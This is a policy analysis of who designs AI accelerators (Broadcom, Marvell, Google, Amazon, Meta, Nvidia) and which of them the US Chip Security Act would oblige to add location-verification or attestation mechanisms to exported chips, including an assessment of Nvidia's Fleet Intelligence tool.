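Broadcom's six customers account for three to five architectures. The four it names are Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which account for three because Anthropic uses Google's. The two unnamed customers could add up to two more.

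Marvell is much smaller than Broadcom. Reuters' *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates* (2026) reports sales of $3.16 billion for the three months to the end of October and a forecast of about $3.9 billion for the next quarter. 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026) reports that Marvell's data-centre revenue rose 75% from a year earlier and that the company expects it to more than double in the current quarter. That revenue includes optical networking gear as well as custom chips. Even if all of Marvell's sales were custom accelerators, they would be about a quarter of Broadcom's.

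The Google agreement could change that, but Google has not promised to spend the widely quoted $120 billion, and the filing calls the purchases "discretionary". The figure comes from a warrant that Marvell gave Google, which is a right to buy Marvell shares at a fixed price. Nearly all of the shares become available in 240 steps, one for each $500 million that Google spends on custom products by the end of Marvell's 2033 financial year. To reach $120 billion, Google would have to spend about $18 billion a year for six and a half years. In August, Marvell expected the whole company to earn that much in its 2028 financial year, according to SiliconANGLE. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* puts Marvell's outlook for custom chips at over $10 billion in fiscal 2029, a year that falls mostly in 2028, and Broadcom already earns more than that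 in a quarter.

Google is the only customer that Marvell names in the filing, and Epoch AI adds Amazon.

### Who could install a security feature

A government might want each accelerator to hold a secret key, sign a location ping with it, and accept firmware updates only from an approved source. Building these features into a custom chip takes at least two companies.

The owner of the architecture has to decide on the block that holds the key, because the chip's start-up sequence depends on it. Broadcom could supply such a block from its own library, lay out one that the customer has chosen or, in principle, add one that the customer never asked for. But a block that no firmware uses can't respond to a ping, and the customer's engineers would want to know why it was there.

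Petrie's proposed hardened off-switch, which spreads thousands of small locks across the silicon, leaves more of the work to the partner. The locks act directly on the chip's circuits and depend little on firmware, so the company doing the physical design could place them. The customer would still have to accept a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps issuing licences.

Broadcom manages production, when each chip gets its secret key, so it is well placed to record the matching public key as the chip leaves the line. A location server needs a list of these public keys. But this access also creates a risk. If a machine elsewhere generates the secret keys and the production line writes them into the chips, a dishonest employee could copy them for use in decoys. It is safer for each chip to generate its own secret key and release only the public key.

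Broadcom may supply firmware for the circuits it owns, such as the high-speed links, but the rest of the firmware normally belongs to the owner of the architecture. A function that answers pings would have to fit into Google's software on a TPU and Amazon's on a Trainium.

The **signing key for updates** matters most for chips already in service, and the owner of the architecture normally holds it. A design partner without the key can't add location verification to chips it has already sold, so a mandate that binds only partners would have no effect on chips already in service.

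The partner may hold the best shipment records. Broadcom knows how many TPUs it delivered, to whom and when. Google knows where it installed its own TPUs, but it may have no list of Anthropic's.

Several companies share these tasks for Anthropic's TPUs. Google set the architecture and presumably controls the firmware key, although it never takes delivery. Broadcom holds the delivery records. Anthropic uses the chips, for now often in data centres that other companies run. In June Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and the first instalment, $35 billion, went towards one gigawatt of chips for Anthropic. The legal owner of those chips may therefore be an investment vehicle that has never handled one. Epoch AI has so far counted all TPUs as Google's in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, but plans to revisit this because of the sales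 to Anthropic.

### Three possible lists

A law could place the duty on the company that owns the architecture, the one that does the physical design, or the one that ships the finished chip. This section compares these options across the seven product lines for which the division of work is reasonably clear: the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, plus the TPU, Trainium, MTIA and Jalapeño. The comparison leaves out Maia, the Chinese chips and the start-ups.

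If the duty falls on owners, the list is Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI.

If the mandate falls on whoever does the physical design, Google, Meta and OpenAI leave the list, and Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip join it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel stay because they do most of this work themselves. That is seven companies again, or eight if Annapurna does enough of Trainium's layout for Amazon to count.

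The list of shippers is the least certain. It includes Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom, plus at least one supplier for Trainium and probably MediaTek. Google may belong on it too, because Hart (2026) reports in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* that Google earned its first direct revenue from TPU hardware in the second quarter of 2026. Some customers now apparently buy the machines and not just time on them. That claim needs a better source, since Hart also mistakenly says that Google issued the warrant in the Marvell deal, when Marvell issued it. If "ships" includes delivering finished servers, the list also includes Dell, Super Micro and many others.

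The next table gives the number of companies for the seven product lines and the three coverage targets, based on shares of computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025.

| Who must comply | All seven lines | 80% of computing power | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the architecture | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Whoever does the physical design | 7 or 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Whoever ships the chip | 6 to 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |

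The count in the 95% column rises because Trainium has two outside partners. Four companies are enough if one partner handles nearly all the chips, but the mandate must bind both partners if they split the work evenly.

Whether the chip's owner or a partner such as Broadcom or Marvell counts as the designer hardly changes the number of designers, but it does change which companies are counted. An owner can do much more than a partner to make a feature work.

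### Would binding two or three partners undo the fragmentation?

Regulating Broadcom is attractive because it works on so many companies' chips. By placing one duty on Broadcom, a government could cover the designs of Google, Meta, OpenAI and any unnamed customers that have their own. It would also get a single set of shipment records. These advantages should grow as custom chips become more common.

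Counting Broadcom as a designer could cut the number of companies a mandate must bind from three to two. In the 2027 scenario where custom chips do well, Nvidia and Google's combined share of new computing power falls to 76%, so reaching 80% takes three owners. If Broadcom made every TPU and the three newcomers, with about 5% between them, were all its customers, then Nvidia and Broadcom alone would supply about 81%. But MediaTek also works on TPUs, and if it made more than about one in twenty, measured by computing power, Nvidia and Broadcom would fall short of 80%.

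Customers can also switch design partners. Google has three on its TPU programme. According to Futurum, Broadcom's role runs through 2031 and Marvell's warrant through fiscal 2033, so Google can shift orders between them without ending either relationship. Hart mentions a reported fourth collaboration, with AMD, on chips that combine an ordinary processor with a TPU, which would put architectures from two owners in a single package. A mandate on Broadcom alone would give a customer that disliked the feature a reason to take its next chip to MediaTek, so the law would have to bind every plausible partner, in Taiwan as well as the United States.

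The customer can also do the work itself, as Amazon already does in part. Customers have an incentive to do so even without a mandate. On a seventh-generation TPU, Google pays about $7,000 a chip above the manufacturing cost to cover Broadcom's help and profit. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Tan as saying that AI companies want custom accelerators because they "prefer to control their own destiny". He was talking about avoiding Nvidia's chips, but those companies may come to want the same independence from Broadcom.

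Switching design partners takes time, though. Tan pointed out that MediaTek's 8t began before Broadcom's 8i and that Broadcom shipped first. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the two chips have different designs, but it fits the general experience that a first project with a new partner is slow. OpenAI is also committed for a while, with its second chip close to tape-out (when the finished layout goes to the factory) and a third in development with Broadcom. Meta's orders run through three generations. Broadcom's customers will therefore probably stay with it for the next two or three years, and a government that wanted quick access to records of custom chips could get a large part of them from that one company.

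A design partner such as Broadcom can refuse to ship a chip that lacks a key-holding block, and a law could require it to refuse. A House text exempts companies that only fabricate chips, but that description fits TSMC much better than Broadcom. Such a requirement would give the chip's owner a strong reason to include the block. The owner would still have to design the start-up sequence, write the code that answers a ping and sign every later update. OpenAI and Google would each do this separately, even if the same Broadcom engineers laid out both chips.

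A partner could usefully reduce the work by offering all its customers the same security block, but just as many companies would have to comply. For the TPU, Google must have the duty to make the feature work, and Broadcom and MediaTek must have a supporting duty to enrol each chip's public key and report where they sent the chip. Anthropic's TPUs need both duties, since Google may never learn where they went and Broadcom presumably can't change what they run.

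## Which designers would the US bills bind?

The Chip Security Act, the closest the United States has come to a chip-feature mandate, doesn't name Nvidia or any other company. It would cover products with certain export classifications when they leave the country or change hands abroad, and the Commerce Department would decide later which companies have to act. Members of Congress have rewritten the bill several times since May 2025, and some changes matter a great deal to Google and Amazon.

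### How the bill reached the defence package

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Senator Tom Cotton's companion bill had the same deadline, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate text, also titled *Chip Security Act*.

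That August, Huizenga drafted a version for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) was a discussion draft with questions in brackets, including one about what record a company must keep. It did not become law, but most of the compromises in the current text first appear there.

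The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026. Three months later, Huizenga offered a longer one as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House probably never voted on it, since his only entry among the first 176 amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's floor list, *H.R. 8800*, is about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House approved its NDAA on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

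The bill fared better in the Senate. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by senior senators, would contain the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China's government objected within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Democrats had meanwhile voted against starting debate on the NDAA because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. The full Senate apparently hadn't passed its version by mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's text.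 The chip measures therefore depended on private negotiations between the two chambers.

Those negotiations are nearly over. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the package within days. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was very likely to become law, but its final wording was not public.

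The June amendment is the best guide to that wording. Faisal describes the agreed measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips shipped abroad, which is closer to the choice of methods in the June text than to the compulsory location check of May 2025. Supporters still describe the bill in the older way. Rocco says in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that exported chips would have to carry location-verification mechanisms. If the negotiators went back to the 2025 wording, cloud companies with their own chips would have much more to do.

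### What the rewriting changed

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for Commerce to impose the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Audits and company statements on the list of mechanisms | No | Yes | Yes |
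| Limit to data-centre chips | None | Chips "marketed" for AI data centres | Chips "designed or marketed" for data centres |
| Companies that only fabricate | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 7 days' notice | Yes, with 30 days' notice |

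A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. This definition makes the check easier to pass, because a ping that rules out China is enough under the June amendment, even if it can't tell Malaysia from Thailand.

For the check, Commerce can choose pings to a trusted landmark server, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, or any other method or combination of methods that it finds convincing. It can also accept a periodic attestation, in which a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that Commerce trusts confirms that it can account for all the chips. For attestation, the American company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A hyperscaler that runs its own data centres can probably meet this condition,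 which requires no change to the chip.

Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require pings for neoclouds in South-East Asia but accept Microsoft's own reports about its data centres in Ireland.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to prepare, and notes that nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case are much easier to set up for a visit on a known date.

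The word "designed" in the June amendment removes an argument that Amazon and Meta could have used to keep their custom chips outside the mandate. The August 2025 draft covered only chips "marketed" for AI data centres. Amazon could have argued that it doesn't market its Trainium chips, since it only rents out time on them, and Meta would have had an even better argument, because it uses its MTIA chips for its own work. Both companies' chips are plainly designed for data centres.

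The amendment may also help designers that have done the least to prepare, because it limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, which would be a year before Commerce has to finish its rule. Nvidia already has attestation software and a prototype of location checking on the H100. A designer with neither could argue that pings were not feasible for its chips on that day, and that Commerce has to accept audits or attestations from it instead.

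Commerce could ask for more later, but this stage is now less ambitious. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study ways to check what work a chip is doing and ways to alter the function of smuggled chips. Those two topics, the closest to usage licences and off-switches, are no longer on the list, though a catch-all for "any other method" remains.

The deadlines are long. If the president signs the law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September, and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Its first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require any. Rehman complains that some of these periods are longer than the time AI may take to become dangerous, and urges people to press Commerce to finish early, since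 the deadlines are only upper limits. At the growth rate given earlier, chips installed before the end of 2027 would still make up over a third of the world's computing power a year later. The rule would not apply to those already abroad unless they moved to another country or passed to a new user.

### Which custom chips are powerful enough?

Under the June amendment, whether the mandate applies to a chip depends on its Export Control Classification Number, the code under which the Commerce Department lists a controlled product. Advanced chips come under 3A090, the computers and boards that contain them under 4A090, and equally powerful products with encryption functions under 5A002.z. The amendment also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", so that a new code doesn't create a loophole. Products with these codes can sometimes still be exported. For example, Nvidia's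 H200 falls under 3A090, but Washington allows some H200 sales to China case by case.

The tests in 3A090 are about performance. Commerce set them in October 2023 and can change them without Congress. They use two numbers:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as most specification sheets do. If a chip is rated at several precisions, the highest result counts.
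- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres.

A chip falls in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The second test stops designers from avoiding the upper tier by splitting one large chip into several small ones that each stay under 4,800. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

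Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The same calculation from the published peak speeds of four custom chips gives these results:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 36,900 | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,300 | 10,400 | 3A090.a |
| Meta MTIA 200 | 354 | 2,830 | 3A090.a, because of its density |
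| Meta MTIA 100 | 102 | 820 | Below both tiers |

The TPU and the Trainium meet the threshold on TPP alone, so their silicon area doesn't matter. The MTIA 200 has a TPP of 2,830 and a 421 mm² logic die, which gives a performance density of 6.7. A die about 14% larger would put the chip in the lower tier, but Meta would gain nothing because the June amendment covers all of 3A090. The MTIA 100's TPP is too low for the chip to be covered at any die size. Epoch AI thinks most of Meta's deployed accelerators are the 100 and 200, so the mandate could miss a good part of them wherever they are.

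Commerce could raise the thresholds, but it would have trouble exempting custom chips as a group that way. To exempt the TPU v7, it would have to set the TPP threshold above 36,900, which would probably also exempt Nvidia's Blackwell B200, a chip with a similar peak speed. A threshold between 10,400 and 15,800 would exempt the Trainium2 but still cover the H100. Trainium3 is more powerful, though, so the exemption would mainly apply to Amazon's older chips.

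The mandate excludes ordinary processors (CPUs) and network switches whose main function is routing traffic. These exclusions partly settle how it would apply to Marvell's agreement with Google, which covers a mixture of products. Marvell's inference accelerators would count if they passed the 3A090 tests. Storage and network controllers almost certainly wouldn't, because they do so little arithmetic. Near-memory compute might or might not count, depending on how much arithmetic the memory chips do.

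### Who would have to comply?

The central sentence of the June amendment requires Commerce to ensure that a secure mechanism covers each exported chip, but it does not specify whose mechanism. Commerce must consult the public on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement" while it writes the rule. In the terms used earlier for TPUs, the duty could fall on the architecture's owner, a design partner such as Broadcom, the exporter or the company that operates the chips abroad.

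The one clue is that the amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the requirement to a company that fabricates chips "unless the person also designs" them. Its drafters evidently expected designers to be on the list. The clause exempts TSMC. Broadcom isn't a fabricator, so Commerce could reasonably treat it as a designer, an exporter or both.

The record-keeping provisions, by contrast, cover almost everybody. Commerce may keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Under the May 2025 bill, it could demand information for this register only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. It can now ask anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. TSMC might therefore have to supply production records, even though it needn't provide any mechanism, and Broadcom could have to hand over its list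 of TPU deliveries.

The provisions on kill switches and hardware do not necessarily stop Commerce from requiring either kill switches or hardware changes. Under them, nothing in the law may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but not directing Commerce to do something may not forbid it. The definition of a chip security mechanism still includes "hardware-enabled" ones, and Commerce may require stronger mechanisms after its later studies. A future administration could therefore try to require new circuits and leave the courts to decide. The limit on feasible techniques makes this very unlikely for the first rule.

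The law also has a small reward for designers that go further. Commerce must report on incentives for building security mechanisms into chips, and include any recommendations for loosening export limits on chips that have them. This could appeal to Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, since cloud companies also need permission to ship their own chips to restricted countries.

### Five chips in five places

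These cases follow the June wording and assume that Commerce picks the lightest mechanism that fits.

When **a Malaysian neocloud buys an Nvidia GPU**, Nvidia or a server builder exports the machine, and one of them would normally have to make sure a mechanism is in place. It is doubtful whether a Malaysian-owned neocloud could use attestation. Commerce could declare the company reliable, but the condition about continuous control is written only for American companies and their subsidiaries. The other options are an audit, in which the neocloud lets inspectors in to see the machines, and a ping, for which Nvidia supplies the software and the neocloud keeps the network open. Nvidia has announced that it will in any case require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

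If the neocloud sells the GPU to another Malaysian company, the sale is an in-country transfer and the requirement applies again, although Nvidia may never learn of it. If the neocloud rents the GPU to a Chinese company, the chip stays where it is and passes every check. Commerce has to study chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but the resulting requirement covers only diversion. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act is meant to deal with remote access by Chinese companies.

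A **TPU in Google's own data centre abroad** also comes under the law, because sending an item out of the country counts as export even without a sale. The amendment has no exception for a company that ships chips to itself. Google can probably comply by attestation, since it owns the chip, runs the building and presumably controls repairs. It would have to keep an accurate inventory and have someone sign a statement periodically. Its chip designers wouldn't have to do anything, and neither would Broadcom unless Commerce asked for delivery records.

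However, many chips never enter the United States. A TPU packaged in Taiwan can go straight to a data centre in Europe. The amendment covers shipments between two foreign countries, which are reexports, but only if US export law already applies to the item. Whether it applies to chips made abroad is complicated, and unless the final rule is clear about this, a company could avoid the mandate by changing its shipping route.

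A **TPU that another cloud company holds abroad** is a harder case. If the holder is American and controls the whole operation, it can sign its own attestation, and Google again has nothing to build. But control may be split. Anthropic, for example, has TPUs in data centres that other companies run, and it could not easily certify continuous control of those. If the holder is a foreign neocloud, Commerce would probably want audits or pings, as it would for the Malaysian GPU.

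As explained earlier, both Google and Broadcom would have to take part for pings to work, and the holder would have to keep the chip connected. Commerce could place the formal duty on the exporter, which might be Broadcom, but a rule that did not bind Google would work only if the exporter could choose audits instead.

Amazon designs, exports and operates the **Trainium chips in its overseas regions** (a region is a group of data centres that serves one part of the world). Outside customers rent time on the chips but never receive them, so the mandate doesn't affect them. Amazon would attest that it can account for every chip. The June wording also requires control of repair and disposal, which the 2025 draft didn't mention, so Amazon would have to track broken chips until somebody destroyed them. A local partner that ran part of the site could complicate compliance, as could a country's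 privacy or data-localisation law. The amendment directs Commerce to be flexible where such laws call for a different approach.

The May 2025 wording would have required much more of both Google and Amazon. Commerce would have had to ensure that companies "outfitted" each chip with location verification before export, however well they guarded their data centres. Amazon would then have needed a secure key on every Trainium it sent abroad and firmware to answer pings.

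An **MTIA in Ohio** is outside the mandate because it is in the United States. Meta has no inventory to report and no software to add, even if the chip is one of the newer models that pass the 3A090 tests. Moving the chip to a European data centre would be an export and would put Meta in the same position as Amazon. A thief who sent it to China would be breaking existing export law, but there would be no mechanism to detect it. The same gap exists for Nvidia GPUs in American data centres, and it matters more there because smuggled Nvidia chips have a ready market in China.

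### The resulting list of designers

If Commerce accepts attestations from American cloud companies, four designers will probably have to do engineering work. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell accelerators to foreign buyers that can't attest for themselves, and some of Google's TPUs now go to other companies. Intel and Google have fewer outside buyers, so they could avoid most of the work if Commerce accepted audits of those buyers. That would leave only Nvidia and perhaps AMD with substantial engineering work.

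If Commerce requires pings for all chips abroad, the list of designers bound by the bills grows to as many as eight. Amazon is added immediately if it has Trainium chips overseas. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are added when they send custom chips that meet the 3A090 criteria to a foreign site. Any of them whose chips lack a built-in key could cite the limit on feasible techniques to argue for delay.

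The number of designers with real work to do therefore depends more on the choice of mechanism than on the definition of a covered chip. The earlier coverage counts also apply only loosely to this law, because they include accelerators everywhere, while the mandate would reach only those that crossed a border or changed hands abroad.

The AI Overwatch Act could give designers a second definition of covered chips to track, since the Senate text on govinfo defines "covered integrated circuit" in its own way. According to Faisal, the act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It regulates sales, whereas the Chip Security Act concerns what happens to a chip after it is sold. The ban would rarely affect a custom chip that its designer never sells, but the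 part on remote access could matter to any cloud company that rents out time on TPUs or Trainiums overseas.

### Foreign designers and the waiver

The mandate is least able to bind Huawei and Cambricon. A Huawei Ascend chip may be "functionally equivalent" to one controlled under 3A090, but Commerce can't easily make Huawei add an American security mechanism to a chip sold from China to a customer in the Gulf. The drafters expected some foreign chips to escape the mandate. Commerce would have to assess each year how competitive those chips are, and it could waive any of the law's requirements if the chips became too much of a problem.

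To do so, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that the government's other export-control powers haven't dealt adequately with the volume of foreign chips outside the rule. The August 2025 draft was narrower, allowing Commerce to grant a waiver only if it had first tried a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and that had failed.

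The amendment doesn't define a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips. Huawei's share of new computing power is small, and much of that computing power presumably stays in China, so a waiver would be hard to justify for now. A few large sales of Ascend chips to neoclouds outside China would strengthen the case for one, and Nvidia would have a strong incentive to point them out. Commerce could then lift the requirement for all the American designers at once, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

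## Is a single dominant vendor easier to hold to a mandate?

The Chip Security Act would bind Nvidia whichever mechanism the Commerce Department chose, and Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. This concentration may make a mandate easier, since a government can reach most of the chips through one company. The past eighteen months have partly tested that idea. Nvidia built a tool that can check its chips but did not endorse a law that would require such checks. Then, during a congressional investigation, it made the tool compulsory for some customers.

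### What a government gains from one vendor

The simplest advantage of having one designer is easier negotiation. A location check involves many small decisions, such as how often a chip must answer a ping, how the regulator gets the list of public keys, and how long a chip may stay silent before an inspector visits. Officials can settle these once with one designer, but with five they must either hold five sets of talks or write a standard loose enough to suit five architectures.

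Nvidia also signs the firmware for every GPU it makes, so it can write the function, test it and release it to customers everywhere without anyone else's agreement. The firmware isn't identical across chip generations, though, and each operator still has to install the update.

Sales records are a third advantage. When Commerce investigators became suspicious of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, they asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). That one request covered every Nvidia chip Megaspeed might have bought, including through server builders, to the extent that Nvidia had records of the sales.

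Some researchers want governments to protect this kind of concentration. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. Barnett imagines an agreement under which states ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as factories make them. Tracking new chips depends on their coming from only a few factories, so Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, Barnett argues, governments should let the equipment go only to places likely to accept verification later.

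This argument is about factories and equipment, and it doesn't extend easily to designers. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a government can count new accelerators at the factory even if dozens of companies design them. But only the designer can make a chip sign a ping. To keep the number of designers small, a government would have to discourage Google and Amazon from making their own chips, even though Google pays about a third as much for a unit of computing power as Nvidia's customers do. Barnett doesn't suggest doing this. The paper's case for concentration can still hold as custom chips grow more common, provided that the same few foundries make them.

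### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best available test of the claim that one vendor can put a check on most of the world's chips. Nvidia introduced it in late 2025 as an optional tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said this limited its value against smugglers, who were unlikely to install it. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

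Most of what the software measures is meant to help run a data centre and has nothing to do with smuggling. A small open-source agent runs on the host machine and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The readings cover power use (including short spikes), temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory traffic, and errors in the memory and the links between chips. They also show whether all the machines have the same drivers and firmware. Data-centre managers want this information because one overheating GPU can slow a job that runs across hundreds of others.

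The integrity check, which runs daily or on request, is the part that would interest a regulator. According to Nvidia, the agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to the company's own Remote Attestation Service, which verifies them and returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia issues the certificates, sets the reference values and runs the verification service. A regulator could check the signatures on its own computers, but it would still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values. This is convenient if the regulator trusts Nvidia, but a regulator that doesn't would have no second source to consult.

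The public descriptions are vague about location. Nvidia doesn't mention timing a chip's replies in its account of the general release. It describes a dashboard that groups machines into "compute zones", meaning machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the software can detect where a GPU is. But if customers name the zones themselves, a smuggler could enrol machines in Shanghai under a Malaysian name.

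EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's system uses not only readings from the servers but also communications latency, which sounds like a ping. If so, it should easily tell a server in Malaysia from one in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

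The agent only observes. It can't change the host's settings, and Nvidia can't use it to switch off a GPU that turns up in China. An owner can remove it, since it is ordinary software on a machine the owner controls. Barnett's much stricter proposal calls for tamper-resistant chips that must prove their location to work. At most, Fleet Intelligence can raise suspicion when a chip stops reporting, and only if someone had enrolled that chip.

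### What the 100,000 figure can show

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It said the tool already covered "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs.

By Huang's count, Nvidia had shipped 7 million GPUs outside China by October 2025, and 100,000 is 1.4% of that. The true share of Nvidia's GPUs is probably lower, because the company has kept selling chips for more than a year after that date. Even if "over 100,000" meant 200,000, coverage would be under 3%.

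This means very few customers had adopted the tool while it was optional, but the comparison can't show how well a compulsory version would work. Many of the 7 million GPUs are in American data centres, where the Chip Security Act wouldn't apply. The most useful denominator would be the number of GPUs held by neoclouds outside the United States, which Nvidia hasn't published. The low share also doesn't mean that most customers object to tracking, since a hyperscaler with its own monitoring software has little reason to install another company's.

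Megaspeed is a more worrying comparison. It has acquired more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023 for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). That is about $34,000 each, a believable average for a mix of Blackwells and older Hopper chips such as the H100. If the number is right, a single customer under criminal investigation may have bought more GPUs than Nvidia's tracking tool covers worldwide.

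Nvidia's limited support for older chips also weakens the idea that one update could reach most chips at once. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the last two. Of the 7 million GPUs shipped by October 2025, 4 million were Hoppers. They made up 57% of the chips and, since a Blackwell has a little over twice the peak speed of a Hopper H100, about 37% of the computing power. The hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because Avellar and Grunewald report a prototype location check on the H100. Nvidia has not extended attestation to Hoppers, but a mandate could require it to, regardless of how many companies design chips.

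Voltgrid News notes that in its November announcement Nvidia also gave no start date or list of covered models, and didn't explain what would happen to an operator that declined. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell it any more chips. That would be a serious threat to a growing neocloud, but not to a company that had already bought the chips it wanted to smuggle.

### How a dominant vendor can resist

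A dominant vendor can be easy to identify but still hard to compel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, joined other trade groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. The groups wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association went further and called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

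Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of what Nvidia thought. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November that he had discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, and he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

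The account calls for some caution because Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, the company didn't respond when the magazine asked about it, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But it fits the other evidence. Nvidia had said that its GPUs could already gather the necessary data, and James Petrie, who proposed the hardened off-switch, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the required key inside its processors. By then, Nvidia was also promoting Fleet Intelligence's attestation to customers.

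The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The association speaks for many chip companies, some of which may have products without a suitable key, so a mandate could be infeasible for them and easy for Nvidia. This is awkward for a regulator, because the company that knew most about feasibility could stay quiet in public while its trade group argued on behalf of the least prepared members. A rival already selling chips with a working location check would have had a commercial reason to contradict the association.

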